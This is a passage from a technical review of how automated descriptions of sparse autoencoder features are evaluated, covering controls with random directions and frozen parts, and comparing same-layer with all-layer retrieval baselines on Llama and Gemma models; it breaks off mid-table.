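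Shen avoids the problem by comparing the two groups of passages directly. The replacement score is the probability that a passage written from the feature's own name activates it more than one written from another name, where 0.5 is chance. (This is the *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms.) On that score, the three sets are much closer together, as the results for one of Shen's tasks show:

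| Test | Autoencoder features | Neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that identify the most strongly activating passages | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Names that identify passages from weak to strong activation | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| Correlation between simulated and true activations | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Generation AUROC | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

### Random directions

One in five random directions gets a name that works, meaning that a language model that sees only the name classifies at least about 17 of 20 passages correctly. Guessing would do that about once in 800 attempts, so these names must describe something real.

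The passages that activate any direction most strongly may well have something in common. Shen's procedure also favours directions with a pattern, since it names only the 162 of about 38,000 that were most useful for predicting trial outcomes. When the test includes weakly activating passages, the pass rate falls by four fifths for random directions and by less than half for autoencoder features. Much of what the names describe is true only of the most strongly activating passages, so the harder test better separates random directions from autoencoder features. The comparison covers one layer of one model and only text about clinical trials.

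A random direction is a useful control, but its expected score is not zero. It has to go through the same procedure as the real features, with the same number of attempts and the same texts. The comparison is particularly important for full activations and activation differences, which Li and colleagues score only with the simulator. A simulator score for such a vector means little without the score for a random vector of the same length.

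### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, train autoencoders in which one part stays random. They build three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
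- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors stay random, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders with 73,728 features each on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each autoencoder, one language model described 200 features and a second classified 100 texts per feature, half that activated the feature and half chosen at random. With one popular design, fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and soft-frozen ones scored 0.88, while guessing would score 0.5. The researchers conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

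The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a decoder direction can change a lot during training and still have a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction. A unit-length decoder direction can be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any unit-length direction at right angles to it. The encoder, which determines when the feature is active, is not constrained at all. The feature could therefore have come to represent a real pattern, and the language model could have described it correctly.

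With a frozen encoder, random vectors determine the activation patterns, and the score falls a long way, with only about 30% of those features scoring above 0.7. This is the more relevant control for descriptions of what activates a feature, and the score passes it, though not perfectly. The test also uses an equal number of random counterexamples, which makes it easier for broad descriptions to score well and may have narrowed all of these gaps.

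The autoencoder with the frozen decoder could serve as a control for retrieval. Its encoder still learns, so its features can have patterns worth describing, but features with similar decoder directions should no longer have similar descriptions. If the directions are uniformly random in this model's 2,304 dimensions, the nearest of 73,728 neighbours would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09, so retrieval should do little better than copying a random feature's description. Shuffling the descriptions in the training set gives nearly the same control without training another autoencoder.

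### Autoencoders for untrained transformers

A related control randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before any training, and copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. Some copies kept the trained token vectors. As a further control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of its token vectors, drawing new noise each time a token appeared.

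A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the main test was fuzzing, which uses highlighted tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues earlier found that a similar score clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

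These results don't show that fuzzing rewards wrong descriptions. A random transformer still gives each token a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on the token "dog". "The word dog" is then a correct description and should score highly. The noise control removes this consistency, and the score collapses as expected. However, a high score can't show that the feature reflects anything the model learned.

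Heap and colleagues find a difference between the models when they look at how many distinct tokens activate each feature. They take the share $p_i$ of a feature's total activation that falls on each token $i$ in its strongest examples, and compute the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rises in later layers as features become less tied to individual words, while in randomised models it stays lower. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, since the noise control has high entropy too. But entropy is useful for dividing up a test set, because an average over thousands of features could hide that a method describes single-token features well and all the others badly.

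### Testing features without descriptions

A description can score badly because it is poor or because the feature has no clear pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, separate the two by leaving out the description. In their *intruder detection* test, a person or language model sees five short texts. Four activate the feature, and one activates other features but not this one. The person or model tries to pick out that one, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

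The two researchers tried this themselves on 105 features of autoencoders for a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They picked the right text 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the top tenth of the feature's activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model can do most of this evaluation. Claude did tend to find features slightly less interpretable than people did.

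Paulo and Belrose also propose a version that needs less compute. It uses a small model to turn each text into a vector, then tests whether the vector for an activating text is closer to those of other activating texts than to those of non-activating ones. Ready-made models did poorly at this, so they fine-tuned one on about 300 features.

Researchers can use intruder detection to judge whether a low score is the description's fault. If people can find the intruder for a feature but its description scores badly on detection, a better description should be possible. If they can't find the intruder, no description is likely to help, and a low score is only weak evidence against retrieval or the explainer. A feature with a high intruder score may still not be distinct from its neighbours, because the intruder may come from a text on a completely different subject.

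### Controls to run beside retrieval

Three controls are enough for a basic comparison between retrieval and an explainer:

| Control | Procedure | What a high score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Give every test feature the same common description | Collision or generous partial credit |
| Swapped descriptions | Give each test feature the description that the same method produced for another | Generic phrasing, or features that are active on almost anything |
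| Neighbour's texts | Test each description on texts that activate either the feature or its retrieved neighbour, but not both | Nothing suspicious: the description separates the feature from its neighbour |

The constant baseline should give every feature the description that scores best on the training features, which may not be the most common one. A vague phrase such as "nouns and names" could earn more partial credit than any exactly repeated description. It also helps to report retrieval's judge score separately for test features whose reference description appears in the training set, since retrieval can produce an exact match only for those features.

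Evaluators should do the swap separately for each method, because methods differ in how generic their descriptions are. Suppose swapped descriptions from retrieval and from Li and colleagues' explainer both got a judge score of 15. Retrieval's real score of 58.5 would then be 51% of the way from 15 to 100, and the explainer's 76.2 would be 72% of the way. If the explainer's swapped score were higher than retrieval's, part of its lead would come from phrases that suit many features. The same swap works for simulation, detection and generation.

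Testing a description on the neighbour's texts is a small version of McCann's discrimination score, with the feature that retrieval copied from as the only comparison. A copied description that is accurate for the neighbour should score below 0.5, because it fits the neighbour better than the feature under test. The reference description should go through the same test, since a reference that scores near 0.5 can't separate the two features. With ten texts of each type, 1,550 test features and three sources of descriptions, this takes 93,000 yes-or-no judgments, or 18,600 calls at five texts per call. Some features will have no texts that separate them from their neighbour. Those features should be counted and set aside, because the copied description may be right for them.

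Random directions are needed when the vectors are not sparse features, as with full activations. Randomised transformers and partly frozen autoencoders are needed only for claims about what the model or the autoencoder has learned. They require training new autoencoders and aren't needed to compare two ways of describing the same features.

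## Retrieving from the same layer or from all layers

In the November 2025 version of their paper, Li and colleagues compared all-layer and same-layer retrieval. All-layer retrieval searches about 4.06 million training features from 31 layers ($S_{\text{train}}$), while same-layer retrieval searches only the 131,022 from the test vector's layer ($S_{\text{train},\ell}$). All-layer retrieval gives better descriptions of held-out Llama features, but same-layer retrieval gives much better descriptions of activation differences.

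### The scores

| Vectors described | Score | All layers | Same layer | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama features | Judge | 58.5 ± 1.0 | 53.9 ± 0.9 | +4.6 | 3.4 |
| Llama features | Simulator | 33.7 ± 0.8 | 29.4 ± 0.7 | +4.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama full activations | Simulator | 38.9 ± 0.7 | 40.7 ± 0.7 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Llama activation differences | Simulator | 18.5 ± 0.6 | 28.6 ± 0.7 | −10.1 | 11 |
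| Gemma 2 9B features | Judge | 32.4 ± 0.8 | 33.1 ± 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.6 |

The figures after "±" are standard errors, and a positive gap favours all-layer retrieval. The last column divides each gap by its own standard error, treating the two scores as independent. For the first row, that is

$$\frac{58.5-53.9}{\sqrt{1.0^2+0.9^2}}\approx\frac{4.6}{1.35}\approx 3.4$$

Chance alone rarely produces a gap of more than two standard errors, so the all-layer advantage for Llama features is almost certainly real. But it is fairly small. Moving 71 of the 1,550 test features from the lowest rating to the highest would produce the same 4.6-point gap.

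The simulator score is useful here because the judge is lenient about near misses, and a larger pool might simply produce more of them. The all-layer descriptions also score higher with the simulator, which means they predict activations better. But both scores are based on the same descriptions of the same features, so they aren't independent confirmations.

A standard error of 1.0 over 1,550 features implies that the individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 39 points, compared with 35 if all five ratings were equally common. Many of the retrieved descriptions must therefore be close to fully right or completely wrong, so retrieval's average of 58.5 can't come mostly from descriptions that are "somewhat related" to the reference.

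The result reverses for activation differences, where all-layer retrieval gets only 65% of the same-layer score. Li and colleagues make these vectors from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, by running the model on pairs such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of" and subtracting one activation from the other. SelfIE scores 21.0 on them, above all-layer retrieval and well below same-layer retrieval.

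The gap for full activations is in the same direction as for activation differences, but is only 1.8 points. Gemma shows no clear difference. The 95% confidence interval for its gap runs from 2.9 points in favour of same-layer retrieval to 1.5 in favour of all-layer retrieval, so an advantage as large as Llama's is unlikely. Li and colleagues give only judge scores for Gemma, so the evidence for the reversal on activation differences comes from one model.

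### Testing the same vectors twice

The last column of the table treats the two scores as if they came from different test sets. In fact, both versions of retrieval describe the same vectors, and a feature with a bad reference description will tend to score low with both. A paired test removes this shared variation by taking the difference between the two scores for each vector and then averaging the differences. If $s_a$ and $s_s$ are the standard errors of the all-layer and same-layer scores, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores across test vectors, the standard error of the gap is

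$$\sqrt{s_a^2+s_s^2-2\rho\, s_a s_s}$$

Setting $\rho$ to zero gives the figures in the table. The true correlation is probably well above zero, because the two versions output the same description whenever the top result across all layers comes from the test vector's own layer. With a correlation of 0.5, the judge gap for Llama features would be 4.8 standard errors instead of 3.4, and the gap for full activations would be 2.6 instead of 1.8.

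Pairing matters most for full activations, where a correlation of only 0.14 would bring the gap to 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. The Gemma gap would need a correlation of about 0.9. A paired test could easily make the apparent advantage for same-layer retrieval on full activations significant, but would probably leave Gemma undecided.

Li and colleagues used paired tests to compare each method with the best one in the table, so they must have a score for every vector. But they don't report a test between the two versions of retrieval.

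The individual differences would also show where the all-layer advantage comes from. When both versions pick the same training feature, the difference is zero, so the entire 4.6-point average gap comes from test features whose best match is in another layer. If half of the test features are like this, they improve by 9.2 points on average, and if nine in ten are, they improve by 5.1. Anyone who reruns the baseline should report the share of test features whose best match is in another layer.

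### The missing row in the February 2026 version

The main table in the February 2026 version has a single row for retrieval, which gives the all-layer scores. A footnote refers readers to an appendix for the same-layer version, but the appendix gives only the formula, without results. In another appendix, Li and colleagues still cite the main table as evidence that all-layer retrieval does better than same-layer retrieval, although the table no longer has the same-layer row. The separate table for Gemma still has both versions.

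The change has little effect on the results for features, since the remaining row is the stronger of the two. It matters much more for activation differences. A reader who sees only the February table will conclude that retrieval scores 18.5 on them, slightly worse than SelfIE, although an existing retrieval baseline scores 28.6. The higher score is also a fairer comparison for a trained explainer.

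Li and colleagues, cited in the appendix, use the all-layer advantage to support the idea that autoencoders at different layers represent things in roughly similar ways. But all-layer retrieval has about 31 times as many candidates as same-layer retrieval, which could produce an advantage by itself.

### How much of the advantage is pool size

The nearest candidate is usually closer when there are more candidates, even if the extra ones all come from the test feature's own layer. All-layer retrieval changes both the number of candidates and the layers they come from, so the 4.6-point gap can't show which change matters.

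The results with smaller training sets allow a rough check. With 1,024 features per layer, each version keeps 55% of its full judge score. This gives four points of comparison:

| Version | Candidates | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer, 1,024 features | 1,024 | about 30 |
| All layers, 1,024 features each | 31,744 | about 32 |
| Same layer, full | 131,022 | 53.9 |
| All layers, full | 4.06 million | 58.5 |

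In the middle two rows, the full same-layer pool has only four times as many candidates as the reduced all-layer pool, but it scores about 22 points higher. Adding the other 30 layers makes the pool 31 times larger but raises the score by only two or three points with the reduced training set, or 4.6 with the full one. Candidates from the same layer seem to help much more, on average, than candidates from other layers.

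Interpolating between these points allows a comparison at equal pool sizes. Same-layer retrieval gains about 24 points as the pool grows from 1,024 to 131,022 candidates, or about 3.5 points for each of the seven doublings. If the gain per doubling is constant, same-layer retrieval would score about 47 with 31,744 candidates, compared with 32 for all-layer retrieval with the same number.

The gain may not be steady, but that doesn't affect the conclusion much. All-layer retrieval gains 26 points over seven doublings. To reach 53.9 with 131,022 candidates, it would have to gain 22 of those points in the first two doublings, which seems very unlikely.

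If each doubling of the same-layer pool adds 3.5 points, a gain of 4.6 points would take a pool about 2.5 times as large. By this estimate, the 3.9 million features from other layers help about as much as another 200,000 from the same layer would. All-layer retrieval probably does better on Llama features because it has many more candidates, even though most of them are less useful.

This estimate is rough because it relies on rounded percentages, one model and one score, and because the last step extends the trend beyond the largest pool that Li and colleagues tested. It also treats all the other layers alike, although a few of them, most likely the neighbouring ones, could supply nearly all the useful candidates.

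The Gemma result is consistent with this. Gemma's all-layer pool is also many times larger than its same-layer pool, but the extra candidates bring no measurable gain. A candidate from another layer replaces a same-layer candidate only if it has a larger inner product with the test feature, so for Gemma that larger inner product doesn't seem to mean a better description.

### Controls that separate size from layer

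A direct test would hold one of the two factors fixed while changing the other. These four pools would do most of the work for Llama:

| Pool | Candidates | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from all layers | 131,022 | Same-layer retrieval |
| Half of each adjacent layer | 131,022 | Same-layer retrieval |
| One other layer | 131,022 | Same-layer retrieval |
| All layers except the feature's own | 3.93 million | Both versions |

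The random sample has about 4,226 features from each layer. If retrieval from it scored 53.9, the same as same-layer retrieval, the layer a candidate comes from would make no difference, and the advantage of all-layer retrieval would be entirely due to its larger number of candidates. The estimate above suggests a score closer to 40. The sample should be redrawn several times, because the score depends on whether close copies of the test features happen to be in it.

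A low score for the random sample would show only that the average layer is a worse source than the feature's own layer. The adjacent layers could still be just as good, and the sample contains few of their features. A pool made from half of the features in each adjacent layer tests this without changing the number of candidates. Layers 0, 2, 4 and 31 have only one adjacent layer available, because layers 0 and 31 are at the ends of the model and layer 3 has no descriptions on Neuronpedia. For these four, the pool can be all of that adjacent layer.

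If retrieving from adjacent layers scored as well as retrieving from the feature's own layer, much of the advantage of all-layer retrieval would come from close copies of the feature one layer away.

Leaving out only the feature's own layer gives a pool of 3.93 million candidates, 30 times the size of the same-layer pool of 131,022. A low score would therefore be the easiest to interpret. If the larger pool scored below the same-layer pool's 53.9 despite its size, that would be strong evidence that the layer matters. If it scored about 58.5, candidates from other layers could fully replace those from the feature's own layer.

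A single search can supply all the pools except the random sample and the half-layers. For each test vector, the program stores the best candidate from each of the 31 layers together with its inner product. It can then find the best candidate in any combination of whole layers by comparing at most 31 stored inner products. Rating all 31 descriptions for each of the 1,550 test features would take 48,050 short calls to a language model judge.

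The results would form a grid, with the test feature's layer on one axis and the candidates' layer on the other. Each cell would have only 50 test features and a standard error of about five points, too large to detect most differences between individual layers. Averaging the cells with the same distance between layers would solve this and show how quickly candidates become less useful as the distance grows. The test set could also be larger, since 500 features per layer would still be less than 0.4% of the dictionary.

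*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) is a precedent for comparing layers by distance. It matches features between consecutive layers (5 and 6 in one model, 12 and 13 in another), between a middle layer and the last, and between the first layer and the last. For each distance, a language model judges whether the matched features are similar in 100 random pairs, which are the same for every matching method.

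The paper also tests matched features without using descriptions. It substitutes the matched feature for the original when the autoencoder reconstructs an activation, then measures how much worse the reconstruction and the model's predictions become. This test would be a useful addition to the retrieval controls because two features can share the description "plural nouns" but have different effects. A copied description would then score well, but the substitution would probably make the reconstruction and predictions worse.

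### Possible reasons for the reversal

With the simulator score, all-layer retrieval scores 4.3 points higher than same-layer retrieval on features but 10.1 points lower on activation differences. A difference between the two scoring methods therefore can't explain the reversal, and the cause must involve the vectors themselves. Li and colleagues didn't test any of the following explanations.

One possibility is that typical vector lengths differ between layers, in which case all-layer retrieval would favour the layers with longer vectors. Suppose a candidate from the right layer has length 1 and a cosine of 0.20 with the test vector, while one from another layer has length 1.5 and a cosine of 0.15. Leaving out the length of the test vector, their inner products are 0.20 and 0.225, so retrieval would choose the worse match. This would be much less likely for a held-out feature with a close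 copy in the pool. If the copy has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, a candidate of length 1.5 would need a cosine above 0.6 to rank higher. Unequal lengths could therefore make retrieval much worse for activation differences but affect it very little for features.

However, Llama Scope's finished decoder directions all have length one, so the explanation works only if Li and colleagues searched some other set of vectors, such as encoder vectors or directions rescaled for each layer. Repeating the search with cosine similarity would show whether the explanation is correct.

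The gap might also come from the component that all activations in a layer share, because a pool drawn from all layers has more chances to include a candidate that points along it. This might help explain the small gap of 1.8 points for full activations. But subtraction cancels the shared component, so this explanation predicts a smaller gap for activation differences, and the actual gap for them is larger, at 10.1 points.

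A different kind of common component could remain after the subtraction. Every pair in CounterFact swaps one subject for another, so the differences may all point in a limited range of directions. Pepper and colleagues found this for their Wikipedia topic vectors, which are also differences. If activation differences are similarly concentrated, retrieval could pick the same few unsuitable features from other layers for many test vectors, lowering their scores. This is easy to check by counting how many distinct training features each version of retrieval picks, and which layers they come from.

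The third possibility is that activation differences have no close match in any layer. If $x$ and $x'$ are the two activations, their difference is roughly

$$x-x' \approx \sum_j \big(f_j(x)-f_j(x')\big)\,d_j$$

This is a mixture of every feature whose activation changed, and it may not resemble any single feature. Searching more layers can turn up a near-duplicate of a held-out feature, but it may turn up only more weak matches for a mixture.

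Those weak matches would also have the drawback of coming from a different layer. Neuronpedia's description of a layer-20 feature is based on texts that activate it at layer 20, but the simulator score for a layer-10 vector depends on how that vector responds at layer 10, where a similar direction may respond to other texts. A better description could outweigh this drawback when the match is very close, but there may be no such benefit when all the matches are weak.

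Going from 131,022 random candidates to 4.06 million would raise the best cosine only from about 0.07 to 0.08. That increase could change which candidate ranks first only when the real matches are about that weak, so random coincidences probably aren't the main problem.

The lack of close matches seems the most plausible of the three explanations, because it doesn't depend on an unusual choice of vectors and also accounts for the all-layer advantage on features. However, it doesn't easily explain why all-layer retrieval loses only 1.8 points on full activations, which are also mixtures of many features. Perhaps the common component influences full activations so strongly that both versions often retrieve poor matches.

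If this explanation is right, same-layer retrieval should do better than all-layer retrieval on held-out features whose best match is weak, even though it does worse on average. Grouping the 1,550 test features by cosine similarity to their best match across all layers, then computing the gap between the two methods in each group, would test this without new descriptions.

### Choosing a pool for a new baseline

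Retrieving from the same layer and retrieving from all layers are both fair to the explainer, because it trains on features from every layer and gets the layer number in its prompt, so retrieval has no information that the explainer lacks. The safest choice for a new experiment is to run both and report them separately for each type of vector, as the November version does.

The two versions are also the extremes of a more general rule, in which the pool contains every training feature from layers within a distance $w$ of the test vector's own:

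$$P_w=\bigcup_{|k-\ell|\le w} S_{\text{train},k}$$

Setting $w=0$ gives same-layer retrieval, and $w=31$ gives all-layer retrieval for Llama. If the useful candidates are mostly in neighbouring layers, a value such as 1 or 2 could do better than either extreme, because it would keep the close copies and leave out millions of candidates that would mostly add wrong answers.

The value of $w$ should be chosen using a separate set of validation vectors. Choosing the value that scores best on the test set would give retrieval the same kind of advantage that SelfIE gets from keeping the best of five attempts. The validation vectors should also be the same type as the test vectors, because a value chosen on features could work poorly for activation differences.

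## Whether a description depends on knowing the feature's layer

All six of Li and colleagues' explainer prompt templates contain the layer number. All-layer retrieval does not use this number when copying a description from one layer to another, so it is useful to know how much the number matters.

### Removing or changing the number

Li and colleagues took 100 prompts and compared the first ten tokens of the explainer's output with and without the correct layer number. 77.3% of the tokens matched the original output when they removed the number, and 75.2% matched when they gave a wrong one.

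The difference between the two figures is probably due to chance. It is only 21 tokens out of 1,000, and the tokens within an output aren't independent, because changing one word usually changes the words after it. If each output either matched completely or not at all, the standard error of each figure would be about four percentage points.

The test measures how stable the descriptions' wording is, not their accuracy. Paraphrases may share few tokens, while "references to rivers in Europe" and "references to rivers in Asia" share almost all of theirs but describe different features. A description can also be worded identically every time and still be wrong. Scoring all three outputs with the judge and the simulator would show whether removing the layer number makes the descriptions worse.

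The 77% match would be easier to interpret alongside two other measurements. The first is the match between descriptions of unrelated features, which won't be zero because so many descriptions begin with "references to" or "terms related to". The second is the match when the prompt is reworded but keeps the correct layer number. If that were also about 77%, removing the layer number would have no more effect than rewording the prompt.

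Deleting the layer number from the prompt wouldn't hide the layer from explainers that need a matrix to convert the vectors to another length. Li and colleagues train a separate matrix for each layer, so the choice of matrix could still reveal the layer.

### Two explanations for a small effect

Suppose the layer number really does add little. In the notation of the training objective, the probability of a description $E$ is then nearly the same with or without the layer $\ell$:

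$$p(E\mid v,\ell)\approx p(E\mid v)$$

One explanation is that similar directions mean similar things at every layer. A vector that represents city names at layer 10 would also represent them at layer 20, so knowing the layer would not help describe it.

The other possibility is that the layer can be inferred from the vector $v$ itself. The same direction could mean different things at layers 10 and 20, but the explainer would detect that a vector is typical of layer 10 and describe it accordingly, which would make the layer number redundant.

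Giving the explainer a wrong layer number doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because its description might not depend on the number in either case. Training does little to make the explainer use the number, since the training data rarely, if ever, pairs the same vector with two layer numbers and two different descriptions.

If meanings are shared between layers, a description can safely be copied from another layer whenever the directions are close. But the copied description could be wrong if the explainer infers the layer from the vector, even when it works without being given the layer number. All-layer retrieval's small advantage on held-out Llama features is consistent with shared meanings, but could also come from its larger pool.

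### Evidence from replaced activations

Li and colleagues tested the second explanation more directly in another task. They ran a model on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced the activation at one token with the corresponding activation from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the model's answer changed and, if so, what the new answer was. They then trained explainers to predict the result from the text, the token, the layers involved and the inserted vector.

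They also trained versions without some of this information. With Qwen3-8B, the share of exactly correct predictions was 65.0% without the layer number and 64.0% with it. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Information given to the explainer | Exactly correct |
|---|---|
| Everything | 48.6% |
| No layer number | 49.7% |
| No token | 47.3% |
| No vector | 45.2% |

The small increases without the layer number may be chance, but there is no sign that removing it does harm. This test is better evidence than the ten-token comparison because it measures accuracy and because the explainer had a chance to learn the task without the number.

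Shared meanings can't easily explain this result, because the right answer depends on the layer. In the Llama training data, replacing the activation at the subject's last token ("Paris") changed the answer in 92% of examples from the first eight layers but only 36% from the last eight. Information about the layer would help the explainer, so the explainer may be extracting it from the vector. However, removing the vector lowers the score by only 3.4 points, so most of the correct predictions don't depend on the vector.

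Li and colleagues trained Llama to predict which token and block of layers a vector came from. There were four blocks of eight layers, and each vector was an average over one block. Given the text and the vector, Llama identified both the correct token and the correct block 98.7% of the time.

The vector must have supplied much of the information about the layer, because the text alone couldn't have produced this accuracy. Some kinds of token are more common in some blocks, but always guessing the most common block for each kind would be right only about 42% of the time in the test data.

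Naming one of 31 layers from a bare feature direction is still much harder than that. The model had the text, so it could in principle have compared the vector with its own activations for the same words. The vectors were also full activations, which carry clues that decoder directions lack, such as length and the average activation that all tokens in a layer share. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, show that activations in Google's Gemma 2 get longer with depth, whereas every finished decoder direction in Llama Scope has length one.

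### Clues to depth in a feature's direction

A decoder direction may itself be informative. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examined features using only the weights of the model and the autoencoder. They compared each feature's encoder vector with the vectors of input tokens to find which tokens would activate the feature. They also compared its decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to score output tokens, to find which tokens the feature promotes. A feature passed if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

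In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers passed the test for output tokens, but over half of those in the last layer did. The pass rate on the test for input tokens was high in the first layers and almost zero after the first third of the model. A decoder direction that clearly promotes a group of related words therefore probably comes from a late layer.

This clue can't distinguish layer 5 from layer 8, where hardly any features pass the output test, and nearly half of the features in the last layer also fail it. The explainer probably can't use the input pattern, because that pattern appears in the encoder vectors and the explainer most likely receives decoder directions.

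The clue's usefulness also depends on the model. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, and its pass rate is high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end. Promoting a group of related words therefore would not distinguish an early Gemma 2 feature from a late one.

### How far features persist

The first explanation requires features to keep both their direction and their meaning from layer to layer. Researchers have tested this by matching features between separately trained autoencoders.

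Balagansky and colleagues matched features between layers of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, using autoencoders with about 16,000 features each. Their method, SAE Match, pairs every feature in one layer with exactly one in another, choosing the pairing that minimizes the total squared difference between their weights. Before matching, they multiply each decoder direction by its feature's activation threshold, which restores some of the differences in scale between layers. Decoder directions alone worked about as well as decoder and encoder vectors together, while encoder vectors alone worked poorly.

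A language model then compared the Neuronpedia descriptions of matched features and rated them as the same, possibly the same or different. Before layer 10, almost none were the same. After that, the share rose. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity between descriptions declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. (Only five layers follow layer 20, so that starting point can't show whether features last longer.)

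The poor results in early layers may come partly from the autoencoders. The average number of active features per token rises from 59 at layer 3 to 125 at layer 4, falls to 68 at layer 5, and varies much less in later layers. When Balagansky and colleagues chose autoencoders with more similar numbers of active features, the matched features reconstructed the next layer's activations better. The one-to-one rule is another problem because it pairs every feature with one in the other layer, even if none there resembles it.

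Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped that rule. They matched each feature to the one whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity to its own, which is the same calculation as retrieval from a single other layer. They compared residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B with features in the previous layer's residual stream and in the outputs of the current layer's attention and feed-forward networks. If only the match in the previous layer was active on the same token, they counted the feature as inherited. After layer 18, inherited features became more common and new ones rarer. In the first six layers, the origins of many features were unclear.

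Laptev and colleagues also tested whether matched features were causally linked. Removing a feature's closest match from the previous layer often stopped the feature from activating, while removing a random one of its five closest matches was much less effective. This is good evidence that the nearest direction one layer back is often an earlier stage of the same feature. To match features across more distant layers, they chain together matches between consecutive layers, because they consider direct matching difficult once meanings have changed.

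Moderate similarity can be misleading even between adjacent layers. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), a layer-1 feature for "cant" or "cantonment" has a similarity of 0.458 to a layer-2 feature for "Cantonese". The words share letters but not a meaning, so one feature's description would be wrong for the other. Another pair, with a similarity of 0.579, is closer in meaning. Its layer-2 feature is for brands such as HTC, and its layer-3 feature is for computer brands and components.

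A rare feature could lack a close match in the next layer just because the two autoencoders learned different dictionaries, even if the model didn't change between layers. *Position* (2025) compares autoencoders trained independently on the small model Pythia-160M. The average similarity between matched features was 0.964 for the most frequently active ones but only 0.514 for the rarest. Comparing layers fairly would require a second autoencoder for the same layer, to show how much of the mismatch comes from training alone.

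### Training one autoencoder on several layers

Another way around this problem is to train a single autoencoder on all layers, as *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) does, so that any feature can be active at more than one layer. A feature might still seem to disappear if later layers represent the same information in different directions. To allow for this, the researchers first applied learned transformations that correct for changes between layers. To their surprise, this didn't obviously make features active at more layers, so changes of direction that such transformations can correct are probably not the main reason features fail to persist.

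A *crosscoder* allows a feature's direction to differ between layers. It computes a single set of feature activations from the activations of several layers, then reconstructs each layer with a separate decoder, which gives each feature its own direction for that layer (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A feature's meaning could stay the same while its direction changes, and retrieval by inner product would then fail to match the feature across layers.

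Crosscoders don't yet reliably measure how many layers a feature spans. In *fmxcoders* (2026), the lengths of a feature's decoder directions were spread evenly across layers, as if the feature were present throughout the model. But on average, only one or two layers effectively determined its activation. The researchers attribute this to the design of standard crosscoders, and their modified version roughly doubled their measure of how well the layers work together. The figure of one or two layers may therefore be due more to the standard crosscoder's design than to the language model.

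These studies support shared meanings between nearby layers, especially later in a model, but not across its whole depth. The first explanation therefore accounts less well for the wrong-number test. If Li and colleagues chose wrong numbers at random, about 70% of them would have been more than five layers away from the correct one. Unless features persist across more layers in Llama than in Gemma, the stable wording suggests that the explainer inferred the layer from the vector or made little use of the number.

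### Features that share a description across layers

In the hand-labelled corpus in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, 106 descriptions occur more than once, and 60 of them (56.6%) appear in at least two layers. McCann argues that features in different layers are always distinct because an autoencoder feature belongs to one layer, so each of these 60 descriptions must refer to different parts of the model's mechanism.

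Features in different layers are distinct by definition. A layer-10 feature and a layer-11 feature have separate encoder vectors and thresholds, and removing one is a different intervention from removing the other. But if both are active on city names, retrieval can correctly copy that description from one to the other. Experiments by Laptev and colleagues also show that features in consecutive layers can be distinct and still causally linked.

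The layer probably matters more when a description covers a feature's effect on the output. The effect of a layer-10 feature passes through many more layers than that of a layer-30 feature before it reaches the next token, so the two could be active on the same words and have different effects. Most Neuronpedia descriptions cover the text that activates a feature, which makes them more suitable for reuse on features in other layers.

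The 56.6% figure isn't strong evidence that meanings persist, either. The features labelled "plural nouns" alone come from 18 combinations of layer and model component. If features were spread evenly over 18 such combinations and descriptions were unrelated to location, even a description used only twice would appear in two combinations 94% of the time. Reused descriptions are therefore more concentrated within single layers than chance would predict. For example, all ten features labelled "she" come from one combination, as do all nine labelled "he".

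The real features aren't spread evenly across layers, and the people labelling them may have reused phrases while working through one layer. Some descriptions may also span layers only because they occur in both of the corpus's models. A better test would compare the share before and after shuffling the descriptions among each model's features.

### Description quality at different depths

Even if a description doesn't depend on the layer number, some layers may be harder to describe than others. Meng and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each of four layers in three sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows how often each explainer's descriptions agreed with the reference on 1,000 filtered features, after training on 12,000 examples:

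| Model | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
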